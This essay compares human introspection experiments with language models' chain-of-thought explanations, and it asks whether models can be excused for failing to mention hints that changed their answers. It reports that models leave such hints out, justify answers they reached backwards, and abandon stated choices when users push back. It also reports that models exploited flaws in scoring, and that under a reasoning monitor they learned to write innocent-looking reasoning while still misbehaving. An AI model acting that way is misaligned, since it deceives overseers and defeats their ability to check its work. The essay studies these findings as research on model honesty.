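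In the accurate models, choices and reports depended more on the same internal mechanisms, as they should if the reports are grounded. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account through some unrelated process and which a test of accuracy alone would not detect.

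Using the same machinery to make a choice and to describe it also doesn't mean that the model observed itself deciding. The model may have stored the fact that Macbeth hates high ceilings and used that fact both to choose his flat and to describe his tastes. It would then be like the person who always takes the bigger home and knows her rule because she adopted it rather than because she watched herself choose.

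## Where the human and model cases differ

Defenders of a model that leaves out a hint that changed its answer can point to the shoppers who never mentioned the stockings' position. But the shoppers were talking to an interviewer, while the model was working through an exam question. Some differences between these situations make the model's omission harder to excuse, and others make it easier.

### Thinking aloud

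Most people in these experiments gave their reasons after choosing, when they had a choice to defend and had to remember how they had made it. A model usually writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the nearest human parallel is thinking aloud, in which a person says what she is thinking as she works on a problem.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out when verbal reports are reliable. They thought psychologists were inconsistent in accepting a participant's spoken "yes", or his answer to a problem, as hard data while dismissing whatever he said while working it out as introspection. They wanted to treat both as behaviour that a theory has to explain, much as a physicist who weighs things needs a theory of how the balance works.

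On their theory, short-term memory holds the information a person is attending to, and thinking aloud puts that information into speech. They distinguish three levels by how much extra work this takes:

- At Level 1, she says something that is already in words, such as a number she is repeating to herself.
- At Level 2, she finds words for something she had in mind in another form, such as an image.
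- At Level 3, she has to select or infer what to say, like a driver who must report every traffic hazard, or a participant who must give his motives.

Speech at the first two levels should leave the thinking unchanged. But when the instructions require information that a person would not otherwise attend to, she has to infer it, and the effort can change how she thinks. Ericsson and Simon attribute inaccurate reports like those in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments to this kind of inference. If a shopper never attended to the position of the stockings, she had no memory of its influence and could only guess. Nisbett and Wilson would agree that she guessed, but Ericsson and Simon expect people to report much more accurately on what they did attend to.

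They are warier of questions asked after a long series of problems. People forget the details of each one, and repeated thinking becomes automatic, which leaves fewer steps to report. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" can then lead people to piece together an answer. People may also know the procedure they used throughout, as someone who always chose the bigger home would.

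Thinking aloud would be a poor guide to ordinary thinking if it changed how well people performed. Fox, Ericsson and Best, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke as they worked and people who worked in silence, covering nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud made no detectable difference to performance (the correlation was −0.03). But people told to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who stayed silent. Every kind of speaking tended to slow people down.

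Speaking could affect thought even if the average is unchanged, because it might help on some tasks and hurt on others. Some researchers have found that it hinders people who are recognising faces or solving problems that need sudden insight, such as Maier's two-cord problem. An unchanged average also doesn't show that the reports are complete.

By this test, a chain of thought looks more like explaining than thinking aloud, because developers have models write one to improve their answers. This resemblance is a reason for caution, because people who have to explain themselves as they choose can shift from looking for the best option to looking for the one they can best defend.

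A model can also write its reasoning before its answer without having computed them in that order. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and arrived at 4. By tracing the model's internal activity, the researchers found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The derivation was therefore closer to a justification, although a reader would take it for thinking aloud.

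A model that is still working towards its answer has nothing to recall, so its failure to mention an influence is harder to excuse. When a hint has already settled the answer, the chain of thought has little advantage over the shopper's explanation.

### Text that does some of the work

A shopper explains a choice after making it, so the explanation can't affect that choice. A model writes piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Its chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer, as written steps do in long division.

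Researchers test how much an explanation's text contributes to the answer by cutting or changing it. In one earlier test, which Barez and colleagues take from Lanham and colleagues (2023), researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. More recent tests have had mixed results. As we saw, replacing the whole text with dots changed many answers, but usually not most of them.

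Sometimes a model departs from its own text without any interference. Arcuschin and colleagues found cases in which a model wrote down a wrong intermediate result and then carried on as if it had written the right one. For example, it might give the long side of a triangle as 16, then calculate the perimeter using the correct length of 13 without mentioning the mistake. The written steps would give a different perimeter.

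These tests are hard to interpret. A model may have several routes to the same answer, and when researchers block one, another can take over. So a step may have mattered in the original run even if removing it doesn't change the answer. If the answer does change, that may be only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would have written.

The text a model writes before answering may improve its answer for reasons unrelated to what the text means. Some models can solve more problems when they first produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Stechly and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that models trained on random or corrupted reasoning steps could do about as well as models trained on correct ones. Part of the benefit may come from the extra computation that each piece of text allows. Similarly, a person may say "let me see" to gain time to think,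 and listeners don't take the phrase as an account of her reasoning.

A model's written reasoning probably matters more on hard tasks. Several research groups argue that when a model can't reach the answer without intermediate steps, it has to write them down, so a reader can learn something from them. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that chains of thought could reveal when models were exploiting flaws in how their work was scored instead of doing the task. Copying a professor's answer takes no intermediate steps, which may be why Gemini 2 Flash never mentioned the answer the professor stated outright but usually mentioned the sum it had to work out.

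Most hint tests therefore measure honesty in cases where the model has least need to write anything down. In these cases, the causal role of the text gives little reason to judge a model more harshly than a person for not mentioning the hint. It would give a strong reason if the model didn't mention a scheme that took many steps to plan.

Barez and colleagues compare a model's chain of thought to human conscious thought. The brain does many things at once, yet people experience a single sequence of thoughts, and a chain of thought similarly simplifies a model's parallel computation. They call this comparison speculative and warn against treating models as human. If the comparison holds, it excuses both people and models for giving a simplified account, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out a hint that changed the answer.

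They also point out that people can catch their own errors, because part of the brain responds to mistakes and conflicts and can make a person stop and reconsider. In a 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues suggested training models to check whether each step follows from the ones before. They conceded that the checker might be as fallible as the reasoning it checked. The check would also miss cases where a model had settled on its answer early and written consistent steps to fit, as in the trigonometry problem.

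### When writing it out does harm

The influences in the coloured-squares experiment and the choices between homes were easy to put into words, but other kinds of knowledge are hard to express. People who study strings of letters built by hidden rules can learn to tell which new strings fit, but can't say how they know. Some studies, though not all, find that people do worse at this when they try to state the rules.

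In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chain of thought makes models worse at six tasks on which verbal thinking makes people worse. One task used strings of letters, for which they made 100 sets of rules. A model saw 15 strings that followed one set and had to say whether a new string did too. Half of the new strings did, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

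| Model | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

Every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with written reasoning. On a smaller set of 440 strings, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

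Written reasoning also made all six models that could process images worse at recognising a face they had just seen. In a third task, models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. With written reasoning, they needed more rounds of practice, in one case over four times as many.

On the other three tasks, written reasoning did not consistently hurt the models. Liu and colleagues think this is because models lack some human limitations and some human abilities. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become less likely to notice the contradiction, but models have been trained on a great deal of formal logic. People can judge how far to tilt a glass of water by imagining the movement, and putting the problem into words can disrupt this skill, but models probably don't have it. People sometimes choose badly when they deliberate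 over many features at once, perhaps because they can't keep them all in mind, whereas a model has the whole list in its prompt.

A match on three of six tasks doesn't show that humans and models share a mechanism, and all these models date from 2024. But the results are further evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its answer. If GPT-4o's answers had already been fixed before it wrote out its reasoning, the reasoning could hardly have lowered its accuracy by 23 percentage points.

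The results also suggest a better excuse for some omissions, which is that a model may respond to a pattern it can't put into words, as people do with the letter strings. This excuse doesn't cover the professor's opinion, which was already in words. A run of worked examples whose answer is always "A" is harder to classify. The pattern is easy to state, but a model might pick it up the way people pick up the letter rules, without representing it in a form it could state.

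### The hint is still in the prompt

Unlike Maier's participants, a model can reread its hint while it writes, so it can't plead that it forgot.

A model that can read a hint in its prompt can name the hint more easily, but it may still not know how the hint affected its answer, because the prompt doesn't show that. Similarly, the psychology students remembered the words "ocean-moon" but gave other reasons for saying "Tide".

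This difference also limits another analogy that Barez and colleagues draw. In some patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When the half without speech starts an action, the speaking half explains it fluently without access to the real cause. A model's chain of thought might similarly give a neat account of processes the model can't access. But the speaking half never received the information that prompted the action, while the model has the hint in its input. The comparison may be fair, but only for what the hint did inside the model. Ferrara's models could not report a change in their internal activity that a simple classifier could detect.

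Ericsson and Simon's way of telling memory from inference is less useful for models. Someone who says only that she broke a problem into smaller goals could be guessing, but if she immediately names goals that fit the problem and the other evidence about how she solved it, she probably remembers them. Such detail is weaker evidence when it comes from a model. If the prompt includes a professor's answer, the model can copy his name and answer into its explanation whether or not they affected its own answer.

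In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss another problem with the written record. A model doesn't change during a conversation. At each turn it reads the conversation so far and continues it, so a researcher could give the transcript to a different model, which would carry on as if it had written the earlier replies. A report based on the transcript may therefore not be about the system making the report. To reduce this problem, Comșa and Shanahan asked for each answer and the report on it in a single response. They add that human memory is also prone to error and that other people can influence it.

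Comșa and Shanahan argue that such a report can still count as introspection in a modest sense, as long as it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Their example is a model's report of its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

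The temperature setting helped cause both answers, and both were right. But the model wasn't always right, and Comșa and Shanahan didn't try to measure how often it was. When they had simply asked the model to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none, and it sometimes treated the question as one about body heat.

The temperature report doesn't qualify as introspective access under the stricter definition used here for people, because the model inferred the temperature from its own behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately choose a looser standard, since some theories hold that human introspection is also just inference from one's own behaviour. But by that standard, anyone in the pain trial who correctly inferred the wheel's influence from their own rating would also count as having introspective access.

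A model therefore doesn't need any special view of its own workings to give better explanations when a prompt contains a hint. Like a bystander, it could report that the prompt contains a professor's answer, that its own answer matches, and that the match might not be a coincidence. This makes a model's failure to mention the hint harder to excuse than the silence of people who had forgotten the cue or never noticed it.

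### Borrowed explanations and trained ones

People draw their causal theories from their culture and their own experience. A language model learns from text how people explain their own behavior, including their mistaken explanations, but its own workings may be nothing like a person's.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Its description included brainstorming, picturing a herd on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, although it could not have read anything aloud. On a charitable reading, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to something in the model's internal activity. But they think it much more likely that the model was imitating how human writers talk about their work, so they don't count the report as introspection.

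Addition provides a more exact case, because researchers could look inside the model. Barez and colleagues report that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Schools teach this method, and it is a sensible guess about how anyone would do the sum. The model's explanation is a good example of an a priori causal theory, except that the theory was about how people add.

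A borrowed theory makes the error easier to understand, but it also makes a model's explanation less trustworthy than a person's. Someone who explains her choice of home by what people generally want is at least one of the people the generalisation describes.

After models learn from text, developers train them further by rewarding good responses. This can make the reasoning more open. Barez and colleagues report that in a comparison by Chua and Evans, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same reasoning training, mentioned them 7 per cent of the time. Both models took the same test, though DeepSeek-R1's rate was higher or lower in other tests. Tanneru and colleagues had only partial success when they trained models specifically to give faithful explanations. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible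 explanations that did not match what caused their answers.

Training can also teach a model to leave its misbehaviour out of its written reasoning. Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read models' chains of thought during training and included its judgement in the reward. Because the reward depended partly on how the reasoning looked, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

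A developer can remove this particular pressure by hiding the chain of thought from whatever assigns the rewards. Even then, training on final answers will still favour whatever reasoning leads to well-rewarded answers, and habits learned in writing answers could spread to the reasoning before them.

Barez and colleagues see a basic difference between models and people, who don't normally undergo training that separates what they think from what they say. People do learn something similar, though. Children learn which reasons adults will accept, and a recruiter learns not to say that she liked a candidate's accent. Some of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have kept quiet because they had learned what sounds foolish. But nobody can adjust a recruiter's thinking and her explanations together, thousands of times, until the explanations satisfy a monitor. If a developer has done this to a model,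 the model's failure to mention a reason can't be excused as ordinary human forgetfulness, and the developer bears much of the blame.

### Running the same model again

Unlike Maier's participants, a model has no memory of earlier attempts when a researcher asks it the same question again, with or without a hint. The researcher can therefore ask the question thousands of times each way and measure how much that hint changes the model's answers.

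Suppose a model answering the same question chooses C in 300 of 1,000 runs without a hint, and in 800 of 1,000 runs with a hint that favours C. The hint raised the chance of C by 50 percentage points, give or take about four. No experiment on Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could have measured the effect of position on one shopper's choice this precisely.

As with the blue jackets, these totals don't show which of the 800 answers the hint changed. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by running the model at its least random setting, as Young did, because the same prompt then nearly always gets the same answer.

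Barez and colleagues note that law and morality stop us from inspecting people's thoughts at will, whereas researchers may examine a model's internal activity as much as they like. They accept that such examination is still difficult in practice. The more detailed methods need a lot of computation on large models, and most analyse single tokens, although reasoning runs over whole sentences.

None of this makes it easier for the model to report a hint, so it doesn't affect whether the model should be excused for not reporting one. It does affect the people who rely on the explanation. Nobody could have checked what the shopper said about her stockings, but a company that uses a model to sort job applications can check the model's explanation by changing one detail of an application and running the model again. Whether the company should therefore hold the model to a stricter standard than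 a person is a separate question.

### The differences side by side

| Difference | People in the experiments | Language models | The model's silence about a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually explain after choosing | Usually write reasoning before answering | Harder to excuse, unless the hint settled the answer first |
| Causal role | The explanation can't affect the choice it explains | The text can help produce the answer | Harder to excuse if the answer needs written steps; little changed if the hint states it |
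| Ease of wording | Can follow patterns they can't describe | Sometimes do worse when they reason in words | Easier to excuse for a subtle pattern, but not for a plain sentence |
| Availability | Rely on memory | Still have the hint in the prompt | Harder to excuse |
| Source of explanations | Culture, rules and their own experience | Text written by people about people | Easier to understand, but the explanation is less trustworthy |
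| Training | Learn socially which reasons are acceptable | Developers can reward or discourage openness | Harder to excuse if training rewarded concealment |
| Repeatability | Can't face the same choice afresh | Can answer afresh thousands of times | No easier or harder for the model, but easier for others to detect |

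## Is human performance a fair standard for model explanations?

People use the human experiments in three ways when they argue about models. Some excuse a model's omissions because people leave things out too. Others require a model's explanations to be at least as accurate as a person's. Researchers can also test models with the psychologists' methods, regardless of what the experiments found about people.

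### People do it too

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner accuses critics of neural networks, which include language models, of "comparative bias", meaning that they fault networks for something they overlook in people. One complaint is that nobody can see how a network reaches its output. Buckner cites the choice-blindness experiments to argue that human decision-making is opaque too, and says that an unbiased assessment would give people and networks similar scores for transparency.

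This is evidence against the idea that people can look inward and report why they decided. It is also a reason not to assume deceit when a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer, since the students who said "Tide" weren't lying when they said they liked the box.

Even if models explain themselves as well as people do, their explanations may not be good enough to rely on. If a new thermometer is as inaccurate as the old one, a nurse still can't tell who has a fever. Similarly, knowing that a person might also have misled him doesn't help someone who has to act on a model's explanation.

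### No worse than people

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli (2020) proposes that an explanation of a machine's decision should help us predict what the machine will do in other cases. Zerilli would require these predictions to be at least as accurate as the ones we can make from a human decision-maker's explanations.

An advantage of this standard is that researchers could measure it. Mayne and colleagues measured something close to it for models, but one of Zerilli's critics knew of no study that had compared human and model explanations.

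The experiments on people don't give a single figure for models to match. None of the stocking shoppers gave position as a reason, and slightly less than a third of Maier's participants eventually named the moving cord. But people choosing between homes reported their decision weights with an average correlation of at least 0.80. These numbers don't measure the same thing, but people clearly did better when the cause was visible and plausible. Someone comparing a model with people could therefore get the result they want by choosing the stocking study as an easy baseline or the home study as a hard one.

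A useful minimum standard must therefore specify which people and which causes it covers. If a model sorts job applications, the people are the recruiters it would replace, and the causes are those that matter in hiring, such as an applicant's name or age.

A model may need to do better than the average recruiter. Ten recruiters with different blind spots will treat different applicants unfairly, but if one model replaces all ten, every applicant faces the same blind spots. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) consider the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that higher stakes call for a higher standard whether a person or an algorithm decides. By that reasoning, a model that affects far more people than the recruiter it replaces should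 meet a higher standard.

### One standard or two?

Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to The Psychologist, the team thinks this is because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. If so, the double standard comes from a mistake, although there could still be good reasons for it.

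Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that there are mostly no good reasons to hold AI explanations to a higher standard than human ones. They start from proposals for AI transparency, such as a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions, and accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. But nobody asks a judge to describe the mental processes behind a sentence. The judge only has to give reasons, and even these may be incomplete, because a judge can settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent to support it.

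They also argue that a description of the inner workings would rarely help. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her evening much better than a list of her brain states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour, by beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. Programs can offer similar explanations. For example, a driver might learn from an insurer's program that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues conclude that if explanations at this level are enough for people, they should be enough for machines, unless machines become much more accurate and fair than people.

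Even if they are right, their argument limits how detailed an explanation must be, but doesn't excuse a model for leaving out a hint or naming the wrong cause. They object to demands for a machine's inner workings, but a model can pass a hint test by giving an everyday reason like Mary's, such as "I chose C because the professor did." The insurer's explanation also has to be accurate, because a driver who gives up night driving and still pays the higher rate has been misled.

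Two philosophers reply that everyday reasons are sometimes the wrong kind of explanation. In 2018, a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led its software to push the nose down. We could say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it, but an investigator needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. They add that we can usually inspect and change a program's design more easily than a brain's, and that we are more responsible for the program's design. They argue that decisions should be as transparent as we can reasonably make them, so we should normally hold programs to a higher standard of transparency than people.

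Zerilli, Knott and colleagues could accept this and still deny that it is a double standard, because "as transparent as is feasible" is a single rule that requires more transparency from whatever is easier to inspect. How much more it requires from a language model than from a person then depends on how easily researchers can trace the model's reasoning.

The same critics also describe programs to which everyday reasons don't apply. An image classifier might detect dogs with a formula that combines the colours of several pixels, and no ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that formula. This is less of a problem for hint tests, because a hint such as a professor's opinion is a sentence anyone can read. But it may well be a problem for explaining what happens inside the model between the hint and the answer.

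### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Another philosopher argues that giving a reason commits people to acting on it later, and that a program's explanations have no such effect. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. She may be wrong about that, but if she hires someone equally inexperienced next week, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. She therefore tends to make experience count from then on, and her explanation becomes a better guide to her decisions.

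This doesn't happen when one program explains another's output. Suppose one program predicts which prisoners will reoffend, partly from their ethnicity, and a second program attributes the predictions to age. The second program's explanation stays wrong until somebody corrects it, because it doesn't change how the first program works.

Later choice-blindness experiments provide some evidence for the human half of this argument. In one, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. In another, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had supported. Many accepted the false answer as their own, and their views were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the new position.

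These results show that a false reason for one choice can shape later choices, but the reason is still false. If the recruiter really rejected the applicant because of his accent, he gains nothing when she starts to judge other people on experience. Colleagues can correct her only if they notice an inconsistency. She might apply her rule strictly to people whose accents she dislikes and leniently to everyone else, and each decision would sound reasonable by itself.

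The argument about programs also fits language models less well than it fits a separate explaining program, because a model's chain of thought can affect its answer, and what it writes early in a conversation can affect what it writes later. But a model's reasons seem to constrain it only weakly. In Wu's experiment, the typical model gave up its choice about nine times in ten when the user disagreed, and a new conversation starts without the old reasons unless someone supplies them. This difference between people and models may not last, because a developer could supply the old reasons or check each new decision against them.

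### Familiar faults and new ones

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be at least as transparent as people, but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. Hill thinks we can tolerate hidden processes in people because these processes are stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe. Human prejudice does great harm, but it is at least predictable. A program trained on different data for a different purpose may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before, and plausible reasons would help to hide that discrimination.

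Hill says this isn't a double standard, because he would be just as wary of people if they came in many new and rapidly changing kinds.

Hill doesn't measure how uniform people's hidden processes are, and the stocking study gives some reason to doubt that they are uniform. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, and later studies found that the favoured position varied. But Hill's argument requires only a difference of degree between people and models. Psychologists have had decades to discover people's biases, while a developer may replace a model within months of the first tests.

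If Hill is right, getting models to give reasons as good as people's won't help much. Users would need some way to check what the reasons leave out.

### What the explanation is for

Some readers don't need to know what produced an answer. If a model proves a theorem, a mathematician can check each line of the proof, even if the model copied it. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it from textbook knowledge. The justification helps a doctor check this diagnosis, but she can't tell from it that the model may fail with a patient who resembles the earlier cases only superficially.

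Someone checking a model for hidden influences needs to know what caused its answer. A plausible justification is very little help, because the model can be expected to give one whether or not something improper affected the answer.

How often a model needs to acknowledge an influence depends on who is reading. Suppose a model mentions an improper influence in 30 per cent of the decisions it affects, close to the rate for Maier's participants. If the influence affects ten job applications, and each explanation independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, an auditor who reads all ten has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one mention. An applicant who reads only his own explanation has a 70 per cent chance of finding none. The same rate could be good enough for the auditor and nearly useless to the applicant. If the model never mentions influences of this kind, as the shoppers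 never mentioned position, reading more explanations won't help the auditor find them.

Human-style explanations carry another risk. The philosopher who argued that giving reasons commits people to them warns that we may trust a machine's reasons because we assume it will stick to them, as we expect a person to.

### An employer's stated reason

Courts can judge why an employer rejected someone without relying on a manager's introspection. In the United States, the standard method comes from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in McDonnell Douglas v. Green. McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft company, had laid off Percy Green, a black mechanic. He then took part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and it rejected him, citing the blockade.

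The Court set out three steps for such cases:

1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant has a chance to show that this reason is a pretext.

The Court also described evidence that Green could use at the third step. Evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious would be especially relevant. The company's earlier treatment of Green and its general record of employing black workers could matter too. The comparison with white workers resembles an experiment with a cue, because it keeps the stated reason the same and tests whether race changes the outcome. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Court described a similar test of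 causation, which changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

The word "pretext" suggests a lie, but a recruiter may sincerely misreport why she rejected someone. If she treats white and black applicants with the same record differently, comparing her decisions can reveal this whether or not she is aware of it.

These checks have limits. The Court held in 1981 that an employer only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, while the applicant has to prove discrimination. In 1993 it held that an applicant can lose even if the court disbelieves the employer's reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues point out that appeal courts are also reluctant to overrule a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. They also doubt that having to justify oneself to a group offers much protection. In one experiment, people were more willing to let someone into a photocopier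 queue if that person said she had to make copies, even though everyone else in the queue presumably had the same reason.

Barez and colleagues hold models to a stricter standard partly because their explanations get less outside checking. In important matters, others can test what a person says against documents and other direct evidence, but people often rely on a model's chain of thought without such a check. This is a good reason to check models, but not to expect them to know themselves better than people do. Rerunning a model with only the applicant's race changed would give a closer comparison than Green could make.

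### Borrowing the tests

The human experiments are most useful as a source of methods. Nisbett and Wilson's observers, Maier's useless hint and the wheel with letters each guarded against a mistake that researchers can also make when studying models. Researchers can use these controls without deciding whether models and people think alike.

Researchers do have to adapt tests designed for people before using them on AI systems. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that such tests, including medical licensing exams, make assumptions that may not hold for AI systems, which might have memorised the material or found a shortcut. Researchers also need to take care with the human data. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticises them for examining machines' performance sceptically but paying little such attention to how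 they select and score the human performance they compare it with.

The shared hint test suggested earlier would give people and models the same task, cue, timing and questions, and researchers would adjust for answers that would have matched the cue anyway. To make the comparison fair, they would also need to correct for people and models that say they were influenced regardless of the cue, and include onlookers to show how much anyone could have guessed.

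### A matched experiment

Suppose researchers choose 20 multiple-choice questions, from easy to very hard, and pick one wrong option in each as the target. Half the participants see a note saying Professor Lee thinks the target is correct. The others see a note saying Professor Lee wrote the question, which doesn't help them answer it. Everyone writes down their reasoning as they work, gives an answer and says what led them to it. Then they answer a direct question: "Did the note about Professor Lee affect your answer?"

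If 4,000 people each answered one question, 100 would see each version of each question. The researchers would have to supervise them, because otherwise some would ask a chatbot. Each model would answer every question 1,000 times with each note, in a new conversation each time.

These are invented results for the people:

| | Note with the professor's opinion | Note with no opinion |
|---|---|---|
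| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chose the target | 1,000 | 400 |
| Chose the target and said the note had affected them | 360 | 40 |

The opinion added 600 choices of the target and 320 reports of influence among the people who chose it:

*corrected acknowledgement rate = (360 − 40) / (1,000 − 400) = 53%*

With samples of this size, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The calculation assumes that the professor's opinion discouraged nobody from choosing the target. It also assumes that people who would have chosen the target anyway are no more likely to claim an influence when the professor agrees with them. They may well be more likely to, which would make the rate too high, and the same could happen with models.

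Readers who don't know which texts came from people would mark the written reasoning and the open answers, and the researchers would calculate a rate for each in the same way. This would separate what people and models mention unprompted from what they admit when asked.

For the observer control, 400 other people would each judge ten of the participants' answers. They would see the question, the note and the answer, but not the reasoning, and say whether the note had affected the answer. Another model, preferably one closely related to the model tested, would judge that model's answers from the same information. The professor's opinion should matter more on some questions than on others. If the participants' reports follow these differences more closely than the observers' judgments do, the participants knew something that the observers didn't. But they might have known only that they were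 guessing, not how the opinion affected their answers.

The researchers should decide beforehand how far below people a model may fall. If they allow ten percentage points, the results could support several conclusions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| People 53%, model 51%, with similar rates of false claims | For this cue, the model does no worse than people |
| People 53%, model 20% | People don't do it to the same extent, so the excuse fails |
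| People 20%, model 53% | The human rate is too low to be a demanding minimum |
| People 10%, model 10% | The excuse holds, but neither explanation is much use to someone looking for hidden influences |
| Neither does better than its onlookers | General beliefs could account for the accuracy of both |

The researchers should then repeat the experiment with a cue that people are unlikely to suspect, such as the target's position in the list of options. If people acknowledge the professor's opinion much more often than position, a model would need to match them on each cue separately. Otherwise, a model that always mentions the professor and never mentions position could match people's average over both cues.
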